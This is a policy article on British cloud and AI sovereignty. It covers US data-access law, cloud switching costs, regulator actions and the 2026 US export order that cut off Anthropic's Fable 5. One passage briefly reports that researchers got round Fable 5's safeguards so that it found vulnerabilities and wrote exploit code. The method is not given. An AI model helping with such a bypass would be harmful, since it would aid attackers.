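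AWS is also offering British chip designers up to £25m in cloud credits. It designs its own AI chips, so it is both a possible customer for these companies and a competitor. If a British chip succeeds, British firms may well be most likely to use it through an American cloud.

### How sovereign are AMD and Nebius?

The private pledges from AMD (up to £2bn) and Nebius (about £1.7bn) are larger than most of these public contracts, but the two companies do quite different things.

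AMD designs chips and does not run a general cloud service, so a British manufacturer cannot rent computing from it. The manufacturer would benefit from AMD's investment only if it led to better products or cheaper capacity from another company. AMD also promised only "up to £2bn", so it could keep its promise while spending much less.

Nebius rents out computing power, so other companies could buy the 65 megawatts of capacity it plans in Britain. If a high-end AI chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that would be enough to run over 30,000 chips.

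A Nebius customer could have its data stored and processed in Britain, so the service would do well on data residency. Data sovereignty is less simple because the company has its headquarters in Amsterdam, which brings in Dutch and European law, and its shares trade in New York, so a careful customer would ask about American law too. Operational control depends on where the company's engineers work and who can shut the service off, and a customer can't tell either from a London address. Nebius also probably relies on American-designed chips.

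A firm that worries about relying on three American cloud companies would gain something from a Dutch one, because a decision by Microsoft or Amazon would not directly affect it. But if the firm wants British courts and managers to make the final decisions, it would gain very little from a Dutch provider or any foreign-owned data centre in Britain.

### The programmes under Burnham

All three public programmes appear to have survived Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister and the break-up of DSIT, but responsibility for them is now more scattered.

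The pooled cloud programme is now with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, where Stephanie Peacock is minister for digital government. It is running late, though Burnham is not to blame for most of the delay. Officials first planned to finish setting it up by December 2025, then in May, under Starmer, moved the date to April 2027 so that they could award the contracts. Ministers now expect the first stage to be in place from late 2027. They might still sign contracts in April, but that looks optimistic because they had not begun the formal consultation by early December.

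The reorganisation put the business department in charge of the chip contracts. The government has not explained why it missed the summer deadline, but the reorganisation may have contributed, since new ministers usually want to review large contracts before approving them. The government also changed how it presents the contracts. The June plan left room for foreign chip companies, but the December progress report lists the contracts under "Buying British" and links them to rebuilding industry.

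This was partly a change of tone, because Starmer's ministers had already promised to use public spending to strengthen security and economic resilience in HM Treasury's *Government procurement to prioritise national security* (2026). Burnham's government added its own purchase scheme in August, in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners of what appears to be the same scheme.

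AIRR seems to have gone to the business department, which published the evaluation. The cloud tender is in a weaker position because its notices are in the name of a department that the government has since dismantled, and a half-designed purchase is easy to postpone when staff are changing offices. The reshuffle probably made little difference to AMD and Nebius, which do not need a minister to approve their budgets.

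### When a buyer could notice

The dates in the right-hand column are estimates, based on the official milestones where there are any.

| Source of change | Next milestone | When a private buyer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled public cloud buying | First stage from late 2027 | 2029 or later |
| AIRR cloud service | Contract award, no date | Late 2027 for eligible small firms |
| AIRR supercomputer | First phase in early 2028 | 2028 for eligible small firms |
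| British chips | Installation by early 2028 | 2029 or 2030 |
| Nebius | 65 megawatts by 2027 | 2027 |
| AMD | Spending over five years, to about 2031 | No clear date |

The 2029 date for pooled buying allows a supplier a year or two to build after it wins a contract. DSIT warned that infrastructure on this scale takes years and needs grid connections and planning permission. Better standard terms could come sooner, perhaps in 2028, if suppliers offer private customers the same ones they have agreed with the government. The date for chips assumes that the supercomputer opens on time and that cloud companies want to see about a year of results. It could be earlier if one of the three winners finds a commercial customer before 2028, and the published terms don't appear to prevent that.

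A company that signs a three-year cloud contract in early 2027 will be due to renew it in early 2030, when it might have a new British region or a cheaper British chip to consider. It has little reason to delay signing in the hope of either, but a seven-year contract could stop it from using new suppliers as they become available.

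## Where data is held and whose law applies to it

A British firm can easily keep its data in Britain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have data centres in the country and operate a large share of its capacity, according to *Mapping the UK's data centres build out* by CITP, a trade policy research centre. But an American court can order an American company to hand over data it can access, even if the data is on a London server, and the customer may never hear about it.

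Even the location of data can be less certain than a contract suggests. In the partner article *A UK data centre is not the same as UK control* (2026), Ethan Ovens of Brightsolid, a Scottish cloud company, wrote that most technologists can name the country where their data is stored, but fewer are sure that every backup and log is kept there, or know who has administrator rights. Brightsolid has a commercial interest in raising these questions, but they are sensible ones to ask any supplier.

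### What the CLOUD Act requires

Microsoft spent several years resisting an American warrant for emails it kept in Ireland. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The act's central provision requires a provider to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

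The Act applies to companies that let users send and receive messages, such as email services and phone companies, and to those that offer computer storage and processing to the public, such as cloud providers. An online shop is not covered just because it has a website, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 white paper *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*.

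The company must also be within the jurisdiction of American courts, though it need not be American. Judges look at how much business it does in the United States or directs there, so a British cloud company with a sales team in New York could receive an order. An American company cannot necessarily avoid an order by putting its London servers in a British subsidiary. The parent may have to produce the subsidiary's data if it has enough control over that data, which the department says depends on the facts.

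"Control" is the hardest part of the test. A company clearly possesses the data on its own machines, but it may also control data held elsewhere if it can freely arrange to produce it. Ownership is irrelevant, so a contract saying the customer owns its data makes no difference. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire et al., 2020) says this test now decides the matter, rather than the data's location.

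Investigators still need legal authority for each request. To get a warrant for an account's contents, they must persuade an independent judge that there is probable cause, and name the crime and the information they want. They can get basic details, such as a customer's name and means of payment, with a subpoena, which is easier to get. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, they can also use a subpoena or a lesser court order to get the contents of cloud storage if they notify the customer first, though they can sometimes delay the notice. They don't have to notify the customer if they have a warrant.

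The Act amended a law that police and prosecutors use, but people often describe it as broader than it is. The business site Verdict, for example, wrote that it gives American intelligence services access to data abroad. Those services have separate powers, including under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and a firm worried about spying should look at those as well.

### How a provider can object

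A provider that receives an order can ask the court to cancel or narrow it. If the provider objects because the order conflicts with a partner country's law, it normally has 14 days to file. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking that law.

The judge can cancel or change the order on this ground only after finding that disclosure would break that law, that the customer is foreign, and that the interests of justice favour doing so. The interests of justice include how important the data is to the investigation, what penalties the provider would face abroad, and whether investigators could get the information another way. The provider must preserve the data while the judge decides, but usually need not hand it over.

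It is unclear how much this would help a British customer. A partner country must have a data access agreement in force with the United States, as Britain does, and its laws must give providers similar opportunities to object. A court might have to decide whether British law does this. The provider would then have to identify a British law that disclosure would break. Data protection law is the obvious candidate, but it allows some transfers to the United States, so the provider could lose.

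The provider also decides whether to object. A customer that doesn't know about the warrant cannot ask its provider to fight it, and a provider may not want to spend money on a case that matters little to its business. Even if a judge has told the provider to keep the order secret, it has the right to tell the designated authority in the partner country that an order for a resident's communications exists.

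### The UK–US agreement

Britain's agreement with the United States, which took effect in October 2022, lets investigators in each country send orders directly to providers in the other for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. It appears to protect British firms. Under the text in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, American orders may not intentionally target anyone in Britain, or any company located or registered there.

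But these limits apply only when American investigators use the agreement. They don't need it to serve a warrant on Microsoft in the United States, and the agreement expressly preserves their other powers. A provider can complain to the British authorities, which can rule that the agreement does not apply to an order that misuses it, but an order valid under American law would presumably still stand.

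According to Salgado (2025), in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement*, British authorities had made 20,142 requests to American providers under the agreement by October 2024, mostly for wiretaps, while American authorities had made 63 to British providers. Salgado, a former Google executive, thought the small American number should ease fears about American surveillance. But it offers only limited reassurance to a British customer of Microsoft, because it would not include a warrant served on Microsoft in the United States for data in London.

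Salgado also reported in March 2025 that the Justice Department had renewed the agreement. Either government can still end it with a month's notice. If one did, Britain would no longer count as a partner country under the CLOUD Act, and American providers would lose the right to object within 14 days. They would instead have to rely on older principles under which American courts weigh the interests of both countries.

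### Three ways to buy a cloud service

A firm choosing a cloud service needs to know who can read its data, who could be ordered to hand it over, and who can switch the service off. The answers differ between a US provider's London region, a US provider's "sovereign" service run by a local partner, and a British-owned provider that depends on American suppliers.

| Service | Who can read the data | Who could receive an order | Who can switch it off |
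|---|---|---|---|
| US provider's London region | The customer, and provider staff with access | The US provider | The US provider |
| US provider's technology, run by a local partner | The customer and the partner's staff, plus the US provider if it keeps access | The partner, and the US provider if it keeps control | The partner at once; the US provider perhaps gradually |
| British provider with US software or support | The customer, the provider's staff, and support staff with access | The British provider, and a US supplier that controls a copy | The British provider, and perhaps the software supplier |

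In all three cases, British authorities can order a company within their jurisdiction to disclose data, and they can also seek it from the customer. The table doesn't account for encryption, which may prevent the provider from reading the data it stores.

**The London region** is the simplest case. The American company holds the data on its own machines, so it has possession and control. Its engineers may also be able to reach the data from abroad. Warren O'Driscoll of the IT services firm NTT Data told Verdict that the big platforms give so many people access to different layers that they can't really guarantee sovereignty. He said the exception would be a new "air-gapped" system, which has no connection to outside networks.

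The risk that a provider switches off its service is separate, because the CLOUD Act covers only the disclosure of data. The usual example is the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. According to the House of Lords Library, Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. American companies that serve a sanctioned person can face fines, and their staff can face prison, so a provider might have little choice but to cut that person off.

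A British manufacturer is unlikely to end up on a sanctions list. A wider government restriction, like the temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models in 2026, is a more realistic risk. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, was "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would shut off digital services to Britain or Europe. That seems right for ordinary cloud services, since a shutdown would badly damage American companies' business abroad, though a hospital may still want a plan for one.

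**The partner-run service** can give much more protection, depending on how the companies build it. In France, Google works with the defence and technology company Thales on a secure cloud called S3NS. If the local partner holds the data and the keys, and the American company cannot access either, an order to the American company should produce little data. If American engineers can log in to fix faults, a court could decide that their employer still has control of the data.

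The partner could also come under American jurisdiction. This applies to Thales, which has large operations in the United States, and to a British partner with American customers. Because the partner runs the service day to day, the American company may not be able to stop it immediately. But the company could withhold updates or licences, and after some months without security fixes the service might not be safe to use.

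The British government has bought a "sovereign" cloud from Google for the Ministry of Defence in a £400m deal. Verdict contrasted this with the French approach of bringing in a national company. A private firm considering a service labelled "sovereign" should find out which approach the service follows, because the label covers both.

**A British-owned provider** offers the best protection against an American order if it has no business in the United States and keeps foreign suppliers away from the data. It can still use American software, because a company that licenses a database program doesn't normally receive a copy of its customers' data. A support contract can be riskier, because an engineer in Texas with a permanent administrator account might be able to copy the whole database. An engineer who only watches a screen for an hour probably doesn't control it.

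BT's Sovereign Cloud has British staff but uses infrastructure from the Texas company Rackspace, which shows why ownership alone is a poor guide. Roberts (2026), Rackspace's director of sovereign cloud, seems to agree. *From data residency to decision rights* urges buyers to look beyond location and find out who operates the infrastructure, and who can access, audit and intervene in it. For BT's service, that means asking what Rackspace's staff can do and whether BT could keep it running without them.

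Customers of a British provider can also lose their service if the provider goes out of business. UKCloud, which the government's chief commercial officer considered the best-placed British company for public sector work, collapsed in 2022. For a small firm, a supplier's bankruptcy is probably a greater danger than an American sanctions order.

### Encryption with the customer's own keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. If the firm keeps the only key on its own equipment, a provider that receives a warrant can hand over the firm's files only in scrambled form. The provider may still have the firm's billing details and login times, which investigators can ask for.

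Who holds the key matters a great deal, because many cloud companies let customers manage keys inside the provider's own system, where the provider may still be able to use them. Cloudflare sells large customers an add-on that lets them choose where it stores their keys and decrypts their web traffic, according to its *Data Localization Suite*. This is useful for a firm with rules about location, but keeping a key in Britain does not by itself deny the provider access to it, and Cloudflare's systems in London can read the traffic they decrypt there.

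Customer-held keys protect data best when it is only stored, as with old backups and archives. They protect it less when the provider's computers have to process it, because software normally has to decrypt records, at least briefly, to search a customer database or calculate a bill.

AI makes this harder to avoid. A firm that asks a cloud-based AI model to summarise a contract can encrypt the contract on its way to the data centre, but the provider's system has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The summary is also readable on that system, and the provider may log both. If the firm connects the model to all its contracts so that staff can ask about any of them, far more of its data will pass through the provider's machines in readable form.

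"Confidential computing" uses special chips to keep data encrypted in a computer's memory and shut out the cloud company's staff. A firm that uses it has to trust the chip maker, which is probably American, and the software around the chip. Researchers can also run calculations directly on encrypted data, but this is still far too slow for large AI models. For its most sensitive documents, a firm may do better to run an open-weight model on its own machines, if it has the staff to maintain it.

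Computer Weekly's opinion article *Why sovereign cloud is a marketing fix, not an architectural one* calls for protecting data through mathematics, across several jurisdictions, instead of through vendor contracts. This is good advice for an archive but less helpful for a chatbot, and encryption cannot stop a provider from closing an account.

A firm's own government may also object to strong encryption. Salgado cited press reports that Britain had tried to make Apple disable some of the encryption on iPhone backups worldwide. A firm that moves its data from an American provider to a British one may escape an American warrant, but it will still be subject to British surveillance law.

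### What British law requires

No general British law makes private firms keep their data in Britain. Most firms may lawfully use a foreign cloud, or an American company's data centre in London. They may have good reasons to prefer a British-owned provider, but a salesperson who says the law requires one should be able to name that law.

Data protection law restricts how firms send personal data abroad. In March 2026, Ian Murray, then a minister at DSIT, set out the rules for transfers to the United States in an answer that the House of Lords Library quoted. Britain has approved certain transfers under an extension to the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, a scheme that American companies can join. For other transfers, a firm needs another safeguard, such as standard contract clauses. Officials considered American laws on government access to data, including the CLOUD Act, before approving the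 scheme.

These rules apply only to information about people, so they cover a retailer's customer list but not an engineering company's designs, unless the design files also contain such information. They can apply even when the main copy stays in Britain, because letting a separate company's support staff abroad open the records may count as a transfer. A firm whose contract specifies a London data centre should still ask where the support staff are.

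**Banks and insurers** have further duties. Their main regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, allow them to use foreign clouds. But a firm remains responsible for the work it outsources, and both the firm and its regulators must be able to access the data and inspect the provider. The firm also needs a plan for leaving the provider. It must meet these duties even if its data is held in Britain, though holding data overseas can make them harder to meet.

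**Government** comes closest to having a rule on where data must be held. Computer Weekly reported that public bodies buying through G-Cloud or Tepas, another purchasing framework, must ensure that data stays in the UK by default. It had also found Microsoft documents describing routine data transfers within the company's cloud, and argued that these transfers affected the whole public sector. Police forces have their own transfer rules under data protection law.

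The government seems less worried about who can order disclosure. Murray said DSIT had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act means for government data. So a public body could follow the location rule and still not know whether an American court could obtain its files. A private company that supplies a public body may have the same location rule in its contract, which would make following it a legal duty for that company.

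### The charge of "sovereign-washing"

Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, has been one of the loudest critics of the hyperscalers' sovereign services. In October, his *Rogue AI is a wake-up call for UK digital sovereignty* (2026) called for an end to Britain's reliance on "sovereign-washed cloud providers". Civo had made the same case in June, when its *The Digital Sovereignty Revolution* (2026) accused some hyperscalers of promoting sovereign clouds with "little or no jurisdictional control" and credited the phrase "sovereignty washing" to Clara Chappaz, a former French digital minister.

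The charge has some merit. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened, which critics tend to leave out. If Microsoft is able to read data held in London, it could not honestly give a different answer about that data.

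But Boost's criticism does not fit every American service equally well. Civo's *How are hyperscalers misleading the cloud industry?* describes sovereignty washing as rebranding partial compliance as full sovereignty. That fairly describes a London region with a new label, but is less fair to a service where a local partner holds the encryption keys and the American company has no access. Civo has an obvious interest in treating the two alike. It has also sold cloud services from a New York data centre, so an American court might well have jurisdiction over Civo itself.

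The hyperscalers mostly answer that they keep data where customers want it and that legal orders for business data are rare. They promise European customers of their sovereign services that their data will stay in European data centres. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would let British customers have their requests to its Copilot AI assistant processed in Britain. Amazon said it had not given the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States since 2020, when it began publishing the number of such disclosures.

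The Justice Department's advice to prosecutors gives some support to the claim that such orders are rare. Under it, prosecutors should generally ask a company for its data before asking its cloud provider, as long as this is practical and won't harm the investigation. That should keep many requests away from the provider. It doesn't help a firm that is itself under suspicion, because prosecutors would worry that a warning might lead it to destroy evidence.

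Boost and the hyperscalers are largely answering different questions, since he describes what American law allows and they describe what has happened so far. A furniture retailer can reasonably rely on that record, because American prosecutors are unlikely to want its sales figures. A law firm defending a client against an American prosecution has much more reason to care about what the law allows, even if nobody has used that power against a similar firm.

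### Cloudflare's case for control

Cloudflare's Christiaan Smit argued in TechRadar that control over data matters more than its location. The CLOUD Act partly supports this view, but Smit meant the customer's control, while an American court would consider the provider's. This applies to Cloudflare's own customers because the company is American.

Cloudflare also argues that sovereign clouds tend to be less resilient and slower in *Data Residency Architecture private beta*, a page inviting customers to try its own competing product. Bron Gondwana, chief executive of the email company Fastmail, made a similar point about resilience in TechRadar's *Data sovereignty is more than a pin on a map*. He imagined an organisation that keeps all its email in one country to meet its sovereignty goals. Its provider then has a long outage in that region, where the backups are also stored.

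The danger is real, even though both companies sell services that compete with local clouds. It comes mostly from keeping everything in one region with one provider, which a firm can avoid without sending data abroad. The firm could put its backups with a second provider in another part of Britain and encrypt them with a key that neither provider holds. It would then have to pay two providers and keep the key safe, because the backups would be useless without it.

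## The cost of leaving a cloud provider or an AI model

A firm that leaves an American cloud provider has to move its data and software elsewhere. For most firms, rewriting software will cost far more than egress fees, the charges for taking data out of a provider's cloud. Complaints about the cost of leaving tend to focus on egress fees, though Amazon and Microsoft waive them for customers who switch.

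A firm can lose access to an AI model much faster. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide within hours. Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing a cloud provider, but only if the firm has prepared for it.

### What keeps customers where they are

Egress fees are hard to study because customers who find them too high stay with their provider and never pay them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, therefore estimated what real customers would pay to leave. In *Appendix M* of its 2025 report on the cloud market, the CMA multiplied the data each customer stored by the provider's list price. On average, moving everything once would cost less than 10% of a year's cloud spending, or less than 5% a year if spread over a three-year contract. The smallest customers would pay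 the largest share of their spending.

AWS and Microsoft objected that the CMA's average ignored discounts and gave small customers as much weight as large ones. Correcting for either would lower the average. But the CMA also compared the fees with each customer's whole bill, including services that hold little data, which makes the fees look smaller than they are for a data-heavy system.

Software licences can also tie a customer to one cloud. Many firms run Microsoft's Windows Server operating system and SQL Server database in the cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of this software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. A firm that moves from Azure to AWS may therefore pay more for the same Microsoft software.

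Large customers often get a discount by committing to a minimum spend with one provider over several years. A customer that leaves early may still have to pay for services it no longer uses. AWS (2024) told the CMA that customers drive these negotiations and that the discounts do not harm competition. The regulator did not include these discounts among the main problems it listed in 2026.

The big cloud providers also sell their own databases, message queues and security tools. These save a firm a lot of work while it stays, but software written for one provider's database may not run on another's. The French cloud company OVHcloud told the CMA that such technical differences were the most important obstacle to switching (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). OVHcloud would gain if customers could leave its rivals more easily, but engineers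 who have moved a large system would probably agree with it.

Retraining staff adds to the cost. An engineer who has spent eight years on AWS knows which settings are dangerous and which error messages to ignore, and would have to learn much of this again on Azure.

### Moving 500 terabytes

Suppose a British firm keeps 500 terabytes with AWS in London, spends £500,000 a year there and wants to move everything to another provider. In early 2024, AWS's list price for sending data over the internet started at 9 US cents a gigabyte and fell in steps to 5 cents for anything above 150 terabytes. The CMA found that the big providers' list prices had hardly changed in five years. If the same rates apply now, the firm would pay about $29,000 (£21,000) in egress fees, or around 4% of its annual bill, which fits the CMA's range.

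The other figures in the table are assumptions, with each engineer costing £100,000 a year including overheads.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fees | List price, or free under the switching scheme | £21,000 or nothing |
| Rewriting and testing software | Six engineers for six months | £300,000 |
| Running both clouds | Three months of overlap | £125,000 |
| Training | Ten people for two weeks, plus courses | £60,000 |
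| Unused spending commitment | One year left, at £400,000 a year | Up to £400,000 |

If the firm waits until its spending commitment ends, its largest cost is rewriting and testing, at about 14 times the egress fees. If it leaves a year early, the unused commitment could cost even more than that work. Egress fees would still be a small part of the total even if AWS had doubled its prices since 2024.

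If the 500 terabytes were a film archive and the firm had almost no software to rewrite, one engineer might manage the move in two months for about £17,000. The egress fees would then be a large part of the cost, and waiving them could decide whether the move was worthwhile.

AI should make the rewriting cheaper. In March 2026 the CMA expected coding agents to reduce the work of switching "at least to a degree", and the agents have improved a good deal since. If they cut the firm's engineering cost by two-thirds, to £100,000, running both clouds for three months would become the largest cost. The firm could shorten the overlap, but it would have less time to find mistakes before customers did.

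### What the competition regulator did

The CMA investigated the cloud market from October 2023 to July 2025 and concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. Each received up to 40% of British spending on cloud services. Google was third with about 10%, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*.

The investigators suggested three remedies: lower charges for moving data out of a cloud, better technical links between clouds, and action on Microsoft's licensing. They also recommended that the CMA's board consider giving both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on their conduct.

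The board chose a milder course. It accepted voluntary steps by both companies on egress and technical links, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (31 March 2026). It also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, which gives it a way to deal with licensing. The CMA's chair, a former Amazon executive, took no part in the decision.

AWS and Microsoft already let customers take their data out for free when they switched. The new terms give British customers 180 days for the move, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. A customer can qualify by leaving just one service. Customers who use several clouds at once pay only what the transfer costs the provider.

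Simon Hansford of Civo called such voluntary commitments "difficult to enforce" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. The CMA indeed cannot fine AWS or Microsoft for breaking these promises. But AWS immediately put its promises into its British customers' contracts, and Microsoft said it would do the same within two months. A customer billed for a transfer that should have been free could therefore rely on its contract, at least until the provider changed the terms.

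The technical links may take longer to help British providers. AWS and Microsoft agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, so engineers won't have to build the connection themselves. They will consider links to other clouds later, so customers moving between American companies will benefit first. The CMA said decisions about sovereignty were for the government, so the changes have not failed by its standards, but they can do only so much for a firm that wants to leave American providers.

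The board was due to review progress after six months, around the end of September. The CMA does not appear to have published the result.

The Microsoft case has moved faster. On 16 October the CMA published its *Proposed decision* (2026), which would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. One concern was that the company makes switching too difficult (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA published the responses on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027.

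Even if the CMA confirms the decision, Microsoft's prices won't change immediately, because the CMA would still have to design rules and consult on them. Cloud licensing is on its list for possible further work, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). A firm negotiating a contract in early 2027 should assume that current licence prices will still apply.

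### How Amazon and Microsoft replied

The two companies denied that their customers are trapped. AWS told the CMA that cloud computing had made it "easier than ever before" to switch between IT suppliers, and that the proposed remedies could damage growth and innovation. Switching is probably easier than when firms bought their own servers and kept them for five years, but that comparison does little to help a firm choosing a provider today judge how hard it would be to leave.

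In March, Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) described the cloud market as "intensely competitive". It pointed out that Google, which had complained about Microsoft, grew faster than either Microsoft or Amazon in the last quarter of 2025. This growth shows that Google can win business, but not that it won the business from Azure customers, since much of it could be new AI work that had never been on another cloud.

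Kip Meek, who chaired the CMA's investigation before resigning, made a better argument for light regulation when he told The Stack that forcing clouds to work together in a particular way could hold back innovation. He thought the voluntary approach to egress and technical links was sensible, and he supported the separate investigation of Microsoft's licensing.

The companies' interests diverge on licensing. Amazon is one of the firms paying Microsoft's higher prices, so a remedy could help it sell more cloud services. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group whose members include Google, estimated that the problem costs the public sector £60m a year. The coalition has a clear interest in the outcome, but the CMA reached its own finding on the price difference and said in March that it had seen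 no material progress.

### MPs call for an "over-correction"

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went much further than the CMA in June 2026. Its report on digital government, *Rewiring the state*, called for a "period of over-correction" to break the government's dependence on a few American suppliers. The MPs wanted departments to reopen contracts to competition, use open standards and prefer open-source software. They also wanted public bodies to spend a minimum share of their technology budgets with British start-ups and smaller firms, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

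The MPs' most specific recommendation concerned Palantir, an American data analysis company that runs a data platform for the NHS. They wanted ministers to end its contract early by using a break clause in February 2027, and to publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026.

HMRC's ten-year contract with AWS, their main example of failed competition, also shows a limit of their remedy, because AWS was the only bidder. Running the competition again would achieve little unless a second company could do the work, and that company would need time and money to prepare. Open standards would help more, because a rival would have less rewriting to include in its price.

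A quota for British firms would not make suppliers easier to leave. A department can become as dependent on a British supplier as on an American one, and the British supplier may be more likely to go bankrupt. The quota could still be worthwhile if the aim is to build up British companies, but ministers should expect it to cost money.

Computer Weekly put government cloud spending at about £10bn a year. This is ten times the official figure and close to the size of the whole British cloud market in 2024, so it is probably a mistake or includes spending on other technology.

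Governments usually reply to select committees within 60 days, and this deadline fell soon after Andy Burnham became prime minister. Like the committee, his government wants to reduce dependence on single suppliers, but its plan to pool public cloud purchases is much less radical than the committee's recommendations. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, had told Computer Weekly that select committees "shine a light; they don't drive change" and that he expected no more than a handful of the recommendations to become policy soon.

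### How British users lost Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

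Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. This suggests the order did little to keep the technique from attackers, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

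The cut-off covered AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as Anthropic's own service, so a British firm that had bought Fable 5 through Amazon also lost access. AWS (2026) had advertised "regional data residency" for its version, but storing data in a chosen region could not prevent the cut-off.

The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored its own service on 1 July. Customers of the three clouds got Fable 5 back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

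When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the filter would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A software company that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have needed to test it again in July.

### Was the order legal?

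The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter covered foreign nationals generally and did not specify which military use it was meant to prevent. Officials also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

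The main legal doubt is whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its code or trained parameters. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

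The government could counter that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review called that argument weak, because the rules do not normally treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release. One customer sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which made a quick ruling less likely.

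The order's legal weakness does little to protect British customers. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. Even if a court had eventually cancelled it, customers would have had no access to the model in the meantime.

### How much did the cut-off matter?

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few British firms can have depended on it for anything important. Anthropic had trouble with its reputation and sales for more than 18 days, but its other models kept working, so a typical customer could go back to the one it had used the week before.

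The companies most at risk were those whose software automatically adopted the newest model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, warned that these companies might not know which of their tools used Fable 5. An order against a model that companies had used for a year would do much more damage.

Having several American suppliers, as Cloudflare recommends, might not have helped a firm that needed the newest technology. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the US government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

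The Commons science committee cited the episode in another report, *Science diplomacy*, on 7 July. It wanted to ensure that Britain kept key technologies it could otherwise lose "at the whim of a foreign government", a phrase quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*. The committee thought the restrictions showed the shortcomings of relying on bargaining power and alliances, and asked ministers to say which capabilities Britain needed to control. Ministers had earlier refused to list them, citing national security.

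"Whim" is a little unfair, since American officials had a security concern and dropped the controls after Anthropic responded to it. But they gave no warning or details, and foreign customers had no say. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* quoted the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, as saying Britain needed "a realistic plan" for critical areas.

The £1.1bn hardware plan would not have protected anyone in June because, as eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) noted, computing capacity does not guarantee access to the best models. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimated that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%. Foreign companies run most of the rest through their own management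 software, and servers in Britain could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

### What a fallback needs

A firm can prepare for the loss of a model by putting a routing layer between its software and the models it uses. This program converts each request into the format a particular model accepts and sends it on. If that model fails to answer, the program tries the next one on a list. Without the routing layer, engineers would have to find and change every place where the firm's software calls the missing model.

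The best order for the list depends on the disruption a firm is preparing for. A firm that used Fable 5 could have put Claude Opus 4.8 second, because it was similar and still available. If the firm is worried about an outage at Anthropic, the next model should come from another company. To keep working under a wider American order, the firm needs at least one model on the list that it can run without an American supplier's permission.

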